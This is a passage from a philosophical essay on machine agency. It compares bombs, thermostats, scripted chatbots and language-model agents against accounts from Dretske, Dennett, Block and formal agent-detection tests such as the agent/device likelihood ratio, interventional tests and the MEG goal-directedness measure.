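But if D explains B, the fact that D explains B does not itself explain B. Dretske could avoid this problem by dropping the reference to learning and saying that a state represents whatever it once occurred with. But then nearly everything would represent something, since almost anything that lasts has occurred with something else. A dent in a car would represent the lamp post the driver hit.

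Dretske replied that what a state represents can still point us to the facts that cause the behaviour. Ludwig answered that we might as well mention those facts directly. If these objections succeed, the distinction between triggering and structuring causes survives, but Dretske loses his main reason for thinking that only learning can make behaviour a thing's own. He needed learning to explain how reasons cause behaviour, and that explanation would fail.

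### Did the model learn, or did someone wire it?

Even without Ludwig's objections, it is unclear what Dretske's requirement implies for language models. The table below applies his distinction to the test devices.

| Device | What triggers it? | What explains why it responds in that way? | Did its own learning play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact bomb | A touch | Its maker's wiring | No |
| Time bomb | Its clock reaches the set time | Its maker's wiring and whoever set the clock | No |
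| Selective sea mine | The right kind of ship comes near | Its engineers' rule | No |
| Homing weapon | Its target turns | Its engineers' steering rule | No, unless they trained it |
| Thermostat | The room cools | Its manufacturer, the electrician and the householder | No |
| If-then chatbot | A message arrives | Its programmer's rules | No |
| Language-model chatbot with written rules | A message arrives | Training, the written rules and the conversation so far | Yes, if training counts as its own learning |
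| Language-model agent | A task, or the result of its last step | Training, the harness and the text that has built up during the task | Yes, if training counts, and perhaps even if it doesn't |

Training can reasonably be called the model's own learning. Developers choose the text and the training procedure, but they don't choose the numbers that training produces, and they mostly don't know what any particular number does. Butlin describes the training of AlexNet, an image classifier, as learning because feedback produces systematic changes inside the system that improve its performance. Pupils also do their own learning, even though their school chooses the syllabus and marks the exams.

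The case against a trained model's autonomy is that its developers decide what counts as a good answer and train it until they are satisfied. During training, the model can't ignore the syllabus and learn something else out of curiosity, as a pupil can. After training, the developers usually keep its numbers fixed, however many customers tell it that it is wrong.

Butlin considers whether a system would stop being an agent if it could no longer learn after training. It would if agents were things that can learn. Butlin prefers to say that agents are things that perform actions, and that whether something is an action depends on the process that led to it. On this view, a system that learned in the right way is still an agent after it stops learning. This seems right, because a pianist who could no longer learn new pieces would still be playing when she played the old ones.

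A fixed model can also pick up new methods from the text it receives. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give the example of a model that knows nothing about multiplication. If its instructions explain how to multiply by repeated addition, it can use that method in every later answer without any change to its trained numbers. A language-model agent that keeps notes on what has failed writes some of its own instructions.

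It is also unclear whose learning the training was. Thousands of conversations may run at once on copies of the same trained numbers, and the training ended before any of them began. Training is a little like evolution, since it provides abilities that every copy has from the start, while a single conversation is more like the experience of one animal. If this comparison holds, much of what a language model does resembles instinct, so it matters whether animals act when they follow instinct.

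### Instinct

A cuckoo hatches in another bird's nest. While still blind and naked, it works its back under the other eggs and heaves them over the side. Nobody taught it to do this, and it has had no chance to practise. If only learned behaviour counts as action, the cuckoo hasn't pushed the eggs out in the sense in which a cat pushes a glass off a table, but has merely caused them to fall.

As Butlin reports, Daniel Dennett asked Dretske why the connection between a state and a behaviour has to come from learning rather than evolution or design. The simplest answer is that otherwise thermostats and plants would be agents. Butlin finds this unsatisfying and grants that a full defence would need more. The answer shows at most that a connection made by evolution or a designer isn't enough for agency. It doesn't show that learning is necessary, because the cuckoo could have something else that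 the thermostat lacks.

The cuckoo also shows that "the behaviour belongs to the maker" and "the behaviour must come from learning" are different ideas. The cuckoo didn't learn what to do, but it has no maker. Someone might therefore count the cuckoo as an agent while excluding every machine. But suppose a laboratory builds a cuckoo's egg molecule by molecule, as an exact copy of a wild one, because a biologist wants a chick that pushes out eggs. It would be very odd to say that the wild chick pushed out the eggs and the laboratory's chick didn't.

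### Objectives that came from outside

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems are agents even in a basic sense. They argue that these systems are rigidly confined to pre-programmed objectives, so their goals are more apparent than real. But they count a bacterium as an agent because it constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive.

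The bacterium didn't choose survival as its objective and can't change it, so if having a fixed objective from outside rules out agency, the bacterium isn't an agent. Formosa and colleagues could answer that the bacterium's objective is its own survival, whereas a chatbot's objective serves somebody else. That is a serious reply, but it is the enactivists' argument about what a system has at stake, and it would apply equally to a machine whose objectives nobody had programmed.

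Their other evidence has weakened. They describe language models as reactive systems that can't adapt to new contexts, which is a poor description of today's coding agents. They have a stronger case for denying that AI systems have full personal autonomy, which requires someone to reflect on her values and be able to revise them. They compare current systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise.

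That comparison works against their conclusion about basic agency. A woman raised to believe that she must always obey her husband may lack autonomy in an important sense, but she still acts when she cooks his dinner. If a machine resembles her, the fact that its values came from outside is a reason to doubt that it is autonomous, but not that it acts.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. When a language model deceives someone after experimenters have given it an objective, its training and input already explain the deception. Chance may affect which words come out, but it doesn't supply an objective. The paper concludes that no existing experiment on deception independently establishes that a model is an agent.

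This is a fair warning about experiments in which someone tells the model what to pursue. Experimenters could remove the instruction and see whether the model still pursues the same end in many different situations. If it does, the objective is at least part of the model, not just the prompt. A critic could still say it came from training and so belongs to the developers. But a person's objectives also come from her genes, upbringing and surroundings. If an objective were someone's own only when nothing outside her explained it, it isn't clear that anyone would have objectives of their own.

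Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil avoid this problem by allowing an agent's original goals to come from a designer or from nature. They require instead that a system's behavior depend on its individual history, the range of actions available to it, and its surroundings, and that its actions change these in turn. An agent must also be able to form new goals. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack open food with a stone may then try the stone on objects it has never seen another monkey open.

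By this standard a single-celled organism is not an agent, because its reaction to light depends on what kind of organism it is, not on anything that has happened to it. So van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude the sort of creature that Formosa and colleagues use as their model of agency. The if-then chatbot is not an agent either, even if it remembers a customer's shoe size, because it forms no new goals.

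Language-model systems get closer. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that the characters in Smallville fit their model within the simulation, because what each character has been through affects its later plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also discuss Coscientist, a system that used the language model GPT-4 to search the web, read manuals, run code and control laboratory equipment. It could carry out a chemical reaction after a short request. But it began each experiment with its memory reset, and partly for this reason they regard it as more like a tool.

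Individual history is a good way to distinguish one agent from others of its kind, but it is less convincing as a requirement for acting at all. A chemist who forgot each experiment as soon as she finished it would still be doing experiments. She could draw on her years of education, but Coscientist could also draw on GPT-4's training. The reset would distinguish Coscientist from the chemist only if we decided that training doesn't count as history.

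### People whom someone designed

Philosophers of free will have asked what follows if someone designed a person's character. Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who assembles a fertilised egg in a woman's womb, in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. Diana can work out what the egg will lead to, and she arranges its atoms so that it will grow into a man called Ernie who, thirty years later, will think carefully about a certain act, judge it best and perform it. According to the zygote argument, Ernie isn't free or morally responsible, and neither is an ordinary man in the same world. The only difference between them is that nobody planned the ordinary man's life, which doesn't seem to matter.

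Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's brain states from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, strict training in his home and community made him selfish before he was old enough to resist. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make him responsible, so the ordinary man isn't responsible either.

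These cases resemble the ways someone might produce a chatbot's replies. A hidden employee could type them, a programmer could write rules for them, or a company could train a model to give them. But the dispute is about whether Ernie and Plum are free and responsible. Few people would deny that the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at birth killed White, or that Ernie did something on the day Diana had planned for. If a designer's intention were enough to stop someone's behaviour from being his own doing, there would be no act of Ernie's to argue about.

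Ernie's case is also a problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's Reality Requirement. If Diana had planned every detail of Ernie's life, her beliefs and desires would explain all his behaviour, so he would seem to fail the requirement. But he would still think and want things. The requirement works well for a marionette, but less well for a mind that someone plans in advance and then leaves alone.

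Neither case refutes Dretske, but both count against the simpler idea that an act can't be yours if someone else designed you to perform it. Ernie spent thirty years learning about the world, and the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at birth also learned as he grew up. Dretske can say that their own learning made their behaviour theirs, even though someone else planned the learning. A critic of chatbots can also point out that Ernie obviously has beliefs and desires, while it is disputed whether any chatbot does.

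### Wolf's android and Ted's robot

Wolf's android that passes for a human being seems to support that idea. Its programmer stays connected to it and determines its responses, from moment to moment if necessary. Wolf concludes that the android only carries out its programmer's plans and that resenting it would make no sense.

In *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, Berkich replies that the person in this story is an operator, not a programmer. The android is like the remotely controlled vehicles used to explore the ocean floor. Being angry when it tricks us makes sense because we are really angry at the operator. If instead someone wrote its program once and then left it alone, Wolf couldn't simply assume that it would still pass for a human being. If it did pass, Berkich argues, whatever makes us think we are responsible agents would be equally true of the android.

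That last step goes too far, because behaviour is not our only evidence about one another. But the distinction between operating and programming is important. In Dretske's terms, the operator's decisions trigger each of the android's movements, whereas a programmer's decisions only explain why later triggers have the effects they do. If an employee secretly types the shop chatbot's replies, the employee is answering customers, but it doesn't follow that a programmer who left the company years ago is answering them today.

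Berkich then considers whether a programmed machine might still get all its agency from its programmer. Ted, a paranoid survivalist, rigs a gun with strings and pulleys so that it fires when anyone opens his door. Later he builds a robot that scans faces and shoots anyone it doesn't recognise as a friend. The robot learns by adding people to its list of friends when it sees Ted talking to them in a normal voice. One day the usual postman is ill and the robot kills his substitute. Berkich says we should scrap the robot and send Ted to a secure psychiatric hospital, just as we should if the gun trap had killed the man.

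Berkich uses such cases to argue that no machine can be an agent. An agent must have original agency, but every machine has only derived agency because someone designed and programmed it. This is also true of a trained machine, which derives its agency from whoever rewarded or punished it. It remains true even if the machine surprises its designer, because the designer gets the credit for a clever surprise.

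Suppose that Ted has a dog instead. He breeds it to be fierce, rewards it for attacking strangers, and teaches it to leave his friends alone. The dog kills the substitute postman. Again we would blame Ted, and nobody would suggest psychiatric care for the dog. But the dog still attacked the postman, even though Ted had arranged for it to. The answer to who should go to hospital is the same for the dog, the robot and the gun trap, so we can't use that answer to decide which of them acted.

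Berkich could reply that the dog was an agent before Ted trained it, whereas the robot started as only a pile of parts. That is true, but then the relevant difference is something the dog has and the robot lacks, perhaps wants of its own. Who supplied the rewards doesn't matter, because if it did, the dog's attack would also be only Ted's doing.

### Two identical chatbots

We can test the importance of origin more directly by holding everything else constant. Imagine two language models with the same numbers, running on the same kind of computer in the same harness. A company trained one, and an engineer with an unlimited lifespan typed in the other by hand. They assign the same odds to every possible next word, so they have the same policy. They also have the same internal workings, whereas the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary lookup machine gives humanlike answers through workings very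 different from a human's.

It matters how the engineer knew what to type. If she copied the numbers from a printout of the trained model, the typed model is as much a product of training as any model that customers use. Companies routinely train a model on one set of computers and copy the resulting file to others, so nearly everyone who uses a language model uses a copy. If a copy typed by hand doesn't count as trained, a copy sent between computers shouldn't either.

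Butlin discusses a more difficult kind of copy, in which one program learns to play a game by reinforcement learning and a second is trained to imitate it, with the first program's moves as the correct answers. Butlin holds that the imitator isn't an agent, even if it always makes the same moves, because its own learning never took account of how one move helps with later ones. Developers do something similar in distillation, where they train a small language model to imitate a larger one. On Butlin's view, the larger model could be an agent even if a perfect imitation of it isn't.

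To remove the learning altogether, suppose that the engineer worked out every number herself, knowing how each would affect the model's replies. Both models then have to repair a program that miscalculates postage. Each runs a test, reads the error message and changes a line of code. The test fails again, so each looks at the table of parcel weights and finds a misplaced decimal point. The natural explanation of why the trained model looked at the table is that its first repair hadn't worked and the error message mentioned a weight. This explanation refers only to events after the task began, and it is also true of the typed model.

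If the trained model is acting here, it is hard to believe that the typed one isn't. Dretske's followers could say that the typed model's internal states aren't about parcels or errors, because it never learned to connect those states with anything. But its states change when a test fails, and those changes lead it to make a working repair. The 1993 reply to Dretske suggests that states like these could come to represent something after the engineer has finished. If so, the typed model might lack thoughts for its first few minutes, but there would be no reason to think it must always lack them.

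The difference in origin matters much more to credit and blame. Suppose both models tell a customer to clean her bath with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off a poisonous gas. The engineer understood what every number would do, so she knowingly arranged for that reply and is to blame for it, much as a bomb's maker is to blame for the explosion. The company that trained the other model may be to blame for failing to test it, but it didn't choose the reply. If the models had instead found an elegant proof, the engineer would deserve nearly all the credit for her model's proof.

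A chatbot's origin can also be useful evidence of how complex it is. In practice nobody can write a language model by hand, and the customer-service programs that people do write by hand are usually simple. If we learn that a programmer wrote all of a chatbot's replies, we can be fairly sure that its internal processing is simple. But then its simplicity is what counts against its being an agent, and we only used its origin to infer that simplicity.

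This also means that a defender of language models can't rely on the fact that nobody wrote their rules. Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train a homing weapon in a simulator that rewards it only for a hit. It learns to make early turns that earn nothing at the time but lead to a hit later, so it would seem to qualify as an agent on Butlin's account. Another weapon steers in exactly the same way, using equations that an engineer wrote. Someone who thinks only the trained weapon is an agent has to say that it pursues the ship, while the other merely ends up where the ship is. The shop could likewise replace its programmer with software that learns from old conversations which paragraph to send in response to which word. If the software arrives at the same rules as the programmer, the chatbot is no closer to being an agent than before.

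## Tests that separate agents from mere mechanisms

Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways to tell from behaviour whether something is an agent. A diver who sees an unfamiliar object following a ship, for example, can watch what it does even if she doesn't know who built it or whether it learned to steer. Most of these proposals start from Daniel Dennett's idea that whether something is an agent depends on how best to predict it.

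### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he calls stances. In the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we predict that it will do what its designer meant it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing anything about its circuits. In the intentional stance, we suppose that it has beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if its beliefs were true. Roughly, Dennett thinks we are justified in treating something as an agent when the intentional stance lets us predict its behavior better than the other two do.

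*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three kinds of example from Dennett. The first is a falling stone. Newton's laws are an easier way to predict its path than saying that it wants to reach the ground, because we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses a network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

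The contact bomb is like the stone, since "it explodes when something touches it" describes everything it does. The shop's if-then chatbot is much the same. Assuming that it wants to help leads to the wrong prediction about the customer who didn't want a refund but got the paragraph on refunds anyway. A language model is more like AlphaGo's network. Nobody can predict its next answer by inspecting its trained numbers, but "it is trying to answer the question" is usually a good guide. Dennett's test therefore groups the simplest chatbot with the bomb and separates both from the language model, regardless of whether the chatbot or the language model is conscious.

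One worry is that this test measures our ignorance. Someone who could calculate the path of every particle in a cat would not need to mention the bird it was stalking. But she would still miss something if she stopped at the particles. The cat would have gone round the other side of the pond if a dog had been in the way, and that is true no matter who is watching.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. An observer starts by giving equal odds to two hypotheses. A device follows some rule that takes inputs to outputs. An agent has some goal and usually takes the best available action towards it. After watching for a while, the observer works out

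P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of that behaviour if the thing is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have, and D is its probability if the thing is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

Orseau and colleagues tested whether a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons was better explained as an agent or a device. An agent would have one of the balloons as its goal. A device would react only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, which still allowed more than 100 trillion rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device hypothesis was much more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9%. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When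 it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, it looked like a device until the researchers allowed for agents that change their goals.

The following example applies the formula to a contact bomb and to a device that follows a target. All its numbers are invented.

An observer watches the bomb at five moments. Twice nobody is near, twice someone walks close by, and the last time someone touches it and it explodes. The observer considers only one goal, hurting people, and supposes that an agent would do the best thing for its goal 90% of the time. Exploding when someone walked by would have served that goal, so the bomb's two failures to do so have a probability of 10% each, and its other three responses 90% each. That makes A = 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.007. There are three situations (nobody near, someone near, someone touching) and two responses, which allows 2³ = 8 rules. If they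 are equally likely and only one fits, D = 1/8.

At each of another five moments, the target is to the left of the device that follows it, straight ahead or to the right, and all three positions occur. The device always turns towards the target. If its goal is to reach the target, A = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. There are 3³ = 27 rules that assign one of three possible turns to each position, and only one fits the device's behaviour, so D = 1/27.

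| | A | D | Probability of an agent | The same, for an observer who has read the plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact bomb | 0.007 | 0.125 | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Target-following device | 0.59 | 0.037 | 94% | 37% |

The last column is for an observer who knows the rule in advance, so D = 1. The following device behaves the same in both columns, yet it is almost certainly an agent for one observer and probably not for the other. Orseau and colleagues accept this because they describe the probability as subjective and dependent on what the observer already knows. But this dependence makes the test a poor way to settle an argument between a critic who has read a weapon's plans and a defender who hasn't.

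The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. If she considers only a second goal, tailored to the bomb, of exploding when touched and at no other time, A rises to 0.59 and the bomb has an 83% chance of being an agent. Orseau and colleagues avoid this on the grid by fixing four goals in advance. In a more general version of the theory, they give less weight to descriptions that take longer to state. A language model's trained numbers would take billions of bits to write out, so in that version the device hypothesis starts with far less weight than the agent hypothesis, even for an observer who has a complete copy of the numbers.

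### What if the actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that something is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. The paper argues that we can't identify agents only from what they actually do, because something can succeed by accident. Its example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost.

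Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose that an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Heading left now gives the 0.7 chance. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will head left, and a clockwork mouse will keep heading right.

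The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. If she makes the cheese appear regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, a series of such experiments identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. One assumption is that the agents choose optimally after every change.

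The table applies both tests to the eight devices, leaving their makers out of account.

| Device | Does a goal predict it better than a short rule? | Would it respond differently if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact bomb | No: "it explodes when touched" is enough | No: it would explode even if that hurt nobody |
| Time bomb | No: "it explodes at noon" is enough | No: it would explode even if its charge were harmless |
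| Selective sea mine | No, once we know which ships set it off | No: it would explode even if its charge couldn't damage the ship |
| Homing weapon | Only for someone who doesn't know its steering rule | No: if its fins worked in reverse, it would steer away from the target |
| Thermostat | Borderline: the rule and the goal are equally simple | No: it would switch on a heater that had begun to cool the room |
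| If-then chatbot | No: its list of words is a better guide | No: it would send the refund paragraph even if every customer left on reading it |
| Language-model chatbot with written rules | Yes: its numbers are no practical guide | Yes, within a conversation, if someone tells it what has changed |
| Language-model agent | Yes: its numbers are no practical guide | Yes, within a task, if the results show that something has changed |

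The homing weapon is flexible enough to pass several other tests. It can follow any turn the target makes, but only as long as its own fins work as its engineers assumed. A cat on ice, by contrast, soon learns to walk differently. Engineers could build a weapon that detects when its fins are reversed and compensates, and by this test it would have a better claim to be an agent than an ordinary homing weapon. That result seems reasonable, though critics of machine agency will not like it.

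The two "yes" entries for language models in the last column are open to dispute. Kenton and colleagues say that a program trained by reinforcement learning generally fails their test once training is over, because its policy is then frozen. A language model's numbers are usually frozen too. But suppose the command a language model uses to save files starts deleting them instead. The model can notice that a file has gone, try the command on a file that doesn't matter, and use a different command from then on. As with Menace, the matchbox machine, we can say either that the model's rule has changed or that a fixed rule has taken in new information. The first description is more useful here, because even a mouse that learns about the ice could be following some fixed rule that determines the mouse's next step from everything it has ever experienced.

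### Counting the maker

By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. An existing thermostat wouldn't adapt to a heater that cools the room, but its designers would have designed it differently if they had known the heater would work that way. The same is true of a frozen program and its training. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

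The same reasoning applies to the contact bomb. If its explosive had worked only in the cold, its maker would have added a way to cool it. The bomb and its maker together therefore adapt, because the maker is a human being and would be an agent without the bomb. Likewise, the shop's chatbot and its programmer together are an agent because the programmer already is one.

The if-then chatbot and the bomb get the same verdict whether or not we include their makers. If we leave the makers out, neither is an agent, and if we include them, both are parts of one. A defender could separate the two only by including the chatbot's programmer and leaving out the bomb's maker, which is hard to justify. Leaving the makers out seems better when the question is whether the machine itself acts. It also gives the same answer for two identical chatbots, one produced by training and the other typed in by an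 engineer, as it should if they would respond to every change in the same way.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* gives a yes or no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) sought a numerical measure instead. They also found that the earlier method could give different answers for essentially the same situation, depending on whether the modeller had listed things like the slipperiness of the ice as separate variables.

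Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, returns to Dennett's idea. It compares how well two guesses predict a system's choices, one that the system is pursuing a certain goal and the other that it is choosing at random. For a single choice among n options,

MEG = max over β of E[log p(choice | situation, β)] − log(1/n)

Here p is the probability that something pursuing the goal with competence β would make the same choice as the system, and E is the average over the system's choices. Because β can take any value, a system that pursues a goal clumsily also gets some credit.

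Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A random guess averages log ½ ≈ −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system also scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

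They also tested the measure on a simulated walk beside a cliff in gusty wind. For a program that walked as well as possible, the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when they enlarged the goal from one square to four. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the program was trying to get there.

The contact bomb does too well on this measure. If its goal is to hurt whoever touches it and otherwise to stay intact, it does exactly what that goal requires. For the choice between exploding and not exploding, it therefore scores 0.69, as high as the mouse that always gets its cheese. MacDermott and colleagues know that any behaviour looks perfectly goal-directed if we invent a goal to fit it. One of their safeguards is to consider only goals about what happens in the world, not goals about the system's own actions. But this safeguard doesn't exclude the bomb, because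 who gets hurt and whether the bomb survives are facts about the world.

They acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables someone measures. They also suggest that looking at how a system works inside might reveal its goals more reliably, and that testing it under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, could help distinguish real goals from ones that merely happen to fit. The bomb's goal would fail that second test. If we made the explosion harmless to the person touching the bomb, something that wanted to hurt her and otherwise to survive would have no reason to explode, but the bomb would explode anyway.

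### No answer without a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency, which they divide into four conditions, and claim that whether a system meets each one depends on a prior decision by whoever is asking:

- The observer has to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of her surroundings.
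- She has to choose which causes to consider before she can say whether the system is the source of what it does. Kenton and colleagues also accept that their results are relative to a choice of variables.
- She needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Otherwise a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
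- She has to decide what counts as adapting. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which is a change in one sense and no change in another.

Abel and colleagues call these four decisions a reference frame, and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to one. Floridi and Sanders made a similar point about levels of abstraction, but they gave a particular set of criteria to use at each level, whereas Abel and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold however we define agency.

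Abel and colleagues are probably right that every test needs such decisions. Their claim that the decisions are arbitrary is less convincing, and they offer no formal proof of it. To measure a mountain's height, we also have to decide where its base is, and people could reasonably disagree about that. But Everest is higher than a small hill on any sensible decision. Likewise, it may be that in every frame anyone would have a reason to use, a cat is an agent and a contact bomb isn't. This is compatible with their suggestion that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain things.

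Even if several frames are equally good, a comparison between two machines should use the same one for both. We shouldn't treat the chatbot's code as unknown while treating the bomb's design as known, or tailor a goal to the bomb but not to the chatbot. When we apply the same frame to both, the if-then chatbot gets the same classification as the bomb in most of the frames discussed here. The classification of language models does change with the frame, mainly because people can reasonably disagree about whether using new information within a conversation counts as adapting.

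### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's imaginary machine is a problem for any test that relies on behaviour alone. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block supposes that programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit within a set time, such as an hour, which would be a huge but finite number. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.

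Block was writing about intelligence, but his example works equally well for agency. His machine is the shop's if-then chatbot with a vastly longer list. If looking up the word "refund" isn't acting, it is hard to see how looking up a longer string would be. Yet the machine would do well on the tests. Describing it as a device would require the whole list, so "it is trying to hold a sensible conversation" would be a far shorter way to predict what it does. It would even seem to adapt, because the list would contain a sensible response to a customer who said that typing "yes" would now cancel her order.

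A defender of behavioural tests can reply that nobody could build the machine. Suppose, modestly, that a conversation has twenty turns, with 1,000 sensible things to say at each. That makes 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. So any real machine that converses well must produce its replies in some more compact way, and good conversation is evidence that it does.

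This is a good reply, but it turns a machine's behaviour into evidence of what goes on inside it, and makes agency depend at least partly on those internal processes. Language models certainly don't store a list of this kind, since they have far too few parameters to hold one. But their more compact method may not involve having goals, so we have to find out by experiment whether it does.

### Experiments on language models

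A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Only the second kind of failure counts against its being goal-directed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities toward the goal it is given. For example, if a model finds nine out of ten mistakes in a spreadsheet when that is its whole task, but only six out of ten when the same check is one step in preparing a budget, it isn't fully using its ability in the second case.

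The experimenters tested early-2025 models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that required combining several abilities, and found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Much more capable models have since replaced them. Few people would be fully goal-directed by this standard either, since most of us sometimes check a spreadsheet less carefully than we could. The result is evidence that these models don't single-mindedly pursue whatever we ask of them, though they may still pursue it to some degree.

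*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) comes closer to the kind of test that Kenton and colleagues had in mind, because the experimenters changed the agent's surroundings to see what it would do. They first checked what the agent could do, then altered its environment in controlled ways and gave it tasks with more than one goal, including goals that mattered only as steps towards others.

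The agent coped well with the intermediate goals and with changes that left a task equally difficult, as mirroring a maze would. It did worse on harder tasks, and its behaviour was affected by irrelevant things that looked like goals. The first two results are what we would expect from something that pursues a goal rather than something that has memorised a route. The distraction is harder to interpret. It might show that the agent partly responds to whatever resembles a goal, somewhat as a sea mine responds to whatever sounds like the right ship. But something that pursues a goal can also be distracted, as a dog on its way to a bone is when it stops for a squirrel.

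The same experimenters addressed the problem that Block's machine raises. They used probes, simple programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to test whether they could recover information relevant to the goal before and after the agent reasoned about what to do. Such evidence could distinguish an agent that keeps track of its goal from a list of stored answers that gives the same results. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, just as the temperature of a bomb's casing carries information about the weather even though the weather plays no part in setting the bomb off. To show that an internal state works as a goal, an experimenter would have to alter that state and see whether the agent started to pursue something else.

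### Scoring a chatbot and a coding agent

Another approach is to inspect how a system is organised and check it against a list. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, João Dias Ferreira requires five things of any agent:

- It has lasting commitments.
- It perceives its situation.
- It appraises how much things matter.
- It selects its behaviour within constraints.
- It revises what it does in the light of results.

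Each of the five required features can be fully present, partly present or absent, and a system that completely lacks any of them is not an agent. Ferreira adds four features that a complete agent would also have, such as deciding for itself when to start acting, and reports what share of all nine a system has.

| System | Share of the nine features | Does it meet the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 22% | No |
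| Scheduled automation rule | 22% | No |
| Chatbot without memory | 33% | No |
| Chat assistant with memory and tools | 39% | Yes |
| Self-play game program | 50% | Yes |
| Coding agent | 56% | Yes |

A contact bomb, which Ferreira doesn't score, would fail for the same reason as the thermostat. Comparing a temperature or the pressure on a fuse with a fixed threshold doesn't count as appraising how much it matters. The shop's if-then chatbot would fail too. Ferreira's chatbot without memory is more capable and can refuse harmful requests and ask for clarification. It fails because it judges each input separately, without drawing on anything it keeps between conversations.

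The coding agent passes because it can weigh a risky step against the state of its task and the likely consequences, then decide whether to act, run a test first or ask. Ferreira gives it only partial credit for this appraisal, but full credit for lasting commitments and for revising its work, since it keeps going until the task is finished or something stops it. This fits the evidence that such agents switch methods when one fails. But Ferreira assigned the scores by inspecting typical systems, not by running an experiment, so they show how to apply the definition and can't show that it is right.

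The two chat systems also score almost the same. They match on eight of the nine features, and the assistant passes because it gets half a point for appraisal where the chatbot gets none. Ferreira recommends marking such close cases and stresses that memory matters only if it changes how the system evaluates a situation. But an assistant's memories commonly reach the language model as extra text in its input. If a customer pasted the same notes into the chatbot's window, the model could weigh them in the same way, but by Ferreira's rules they would be part of the input and the chatbot still wouldn't be an agent.
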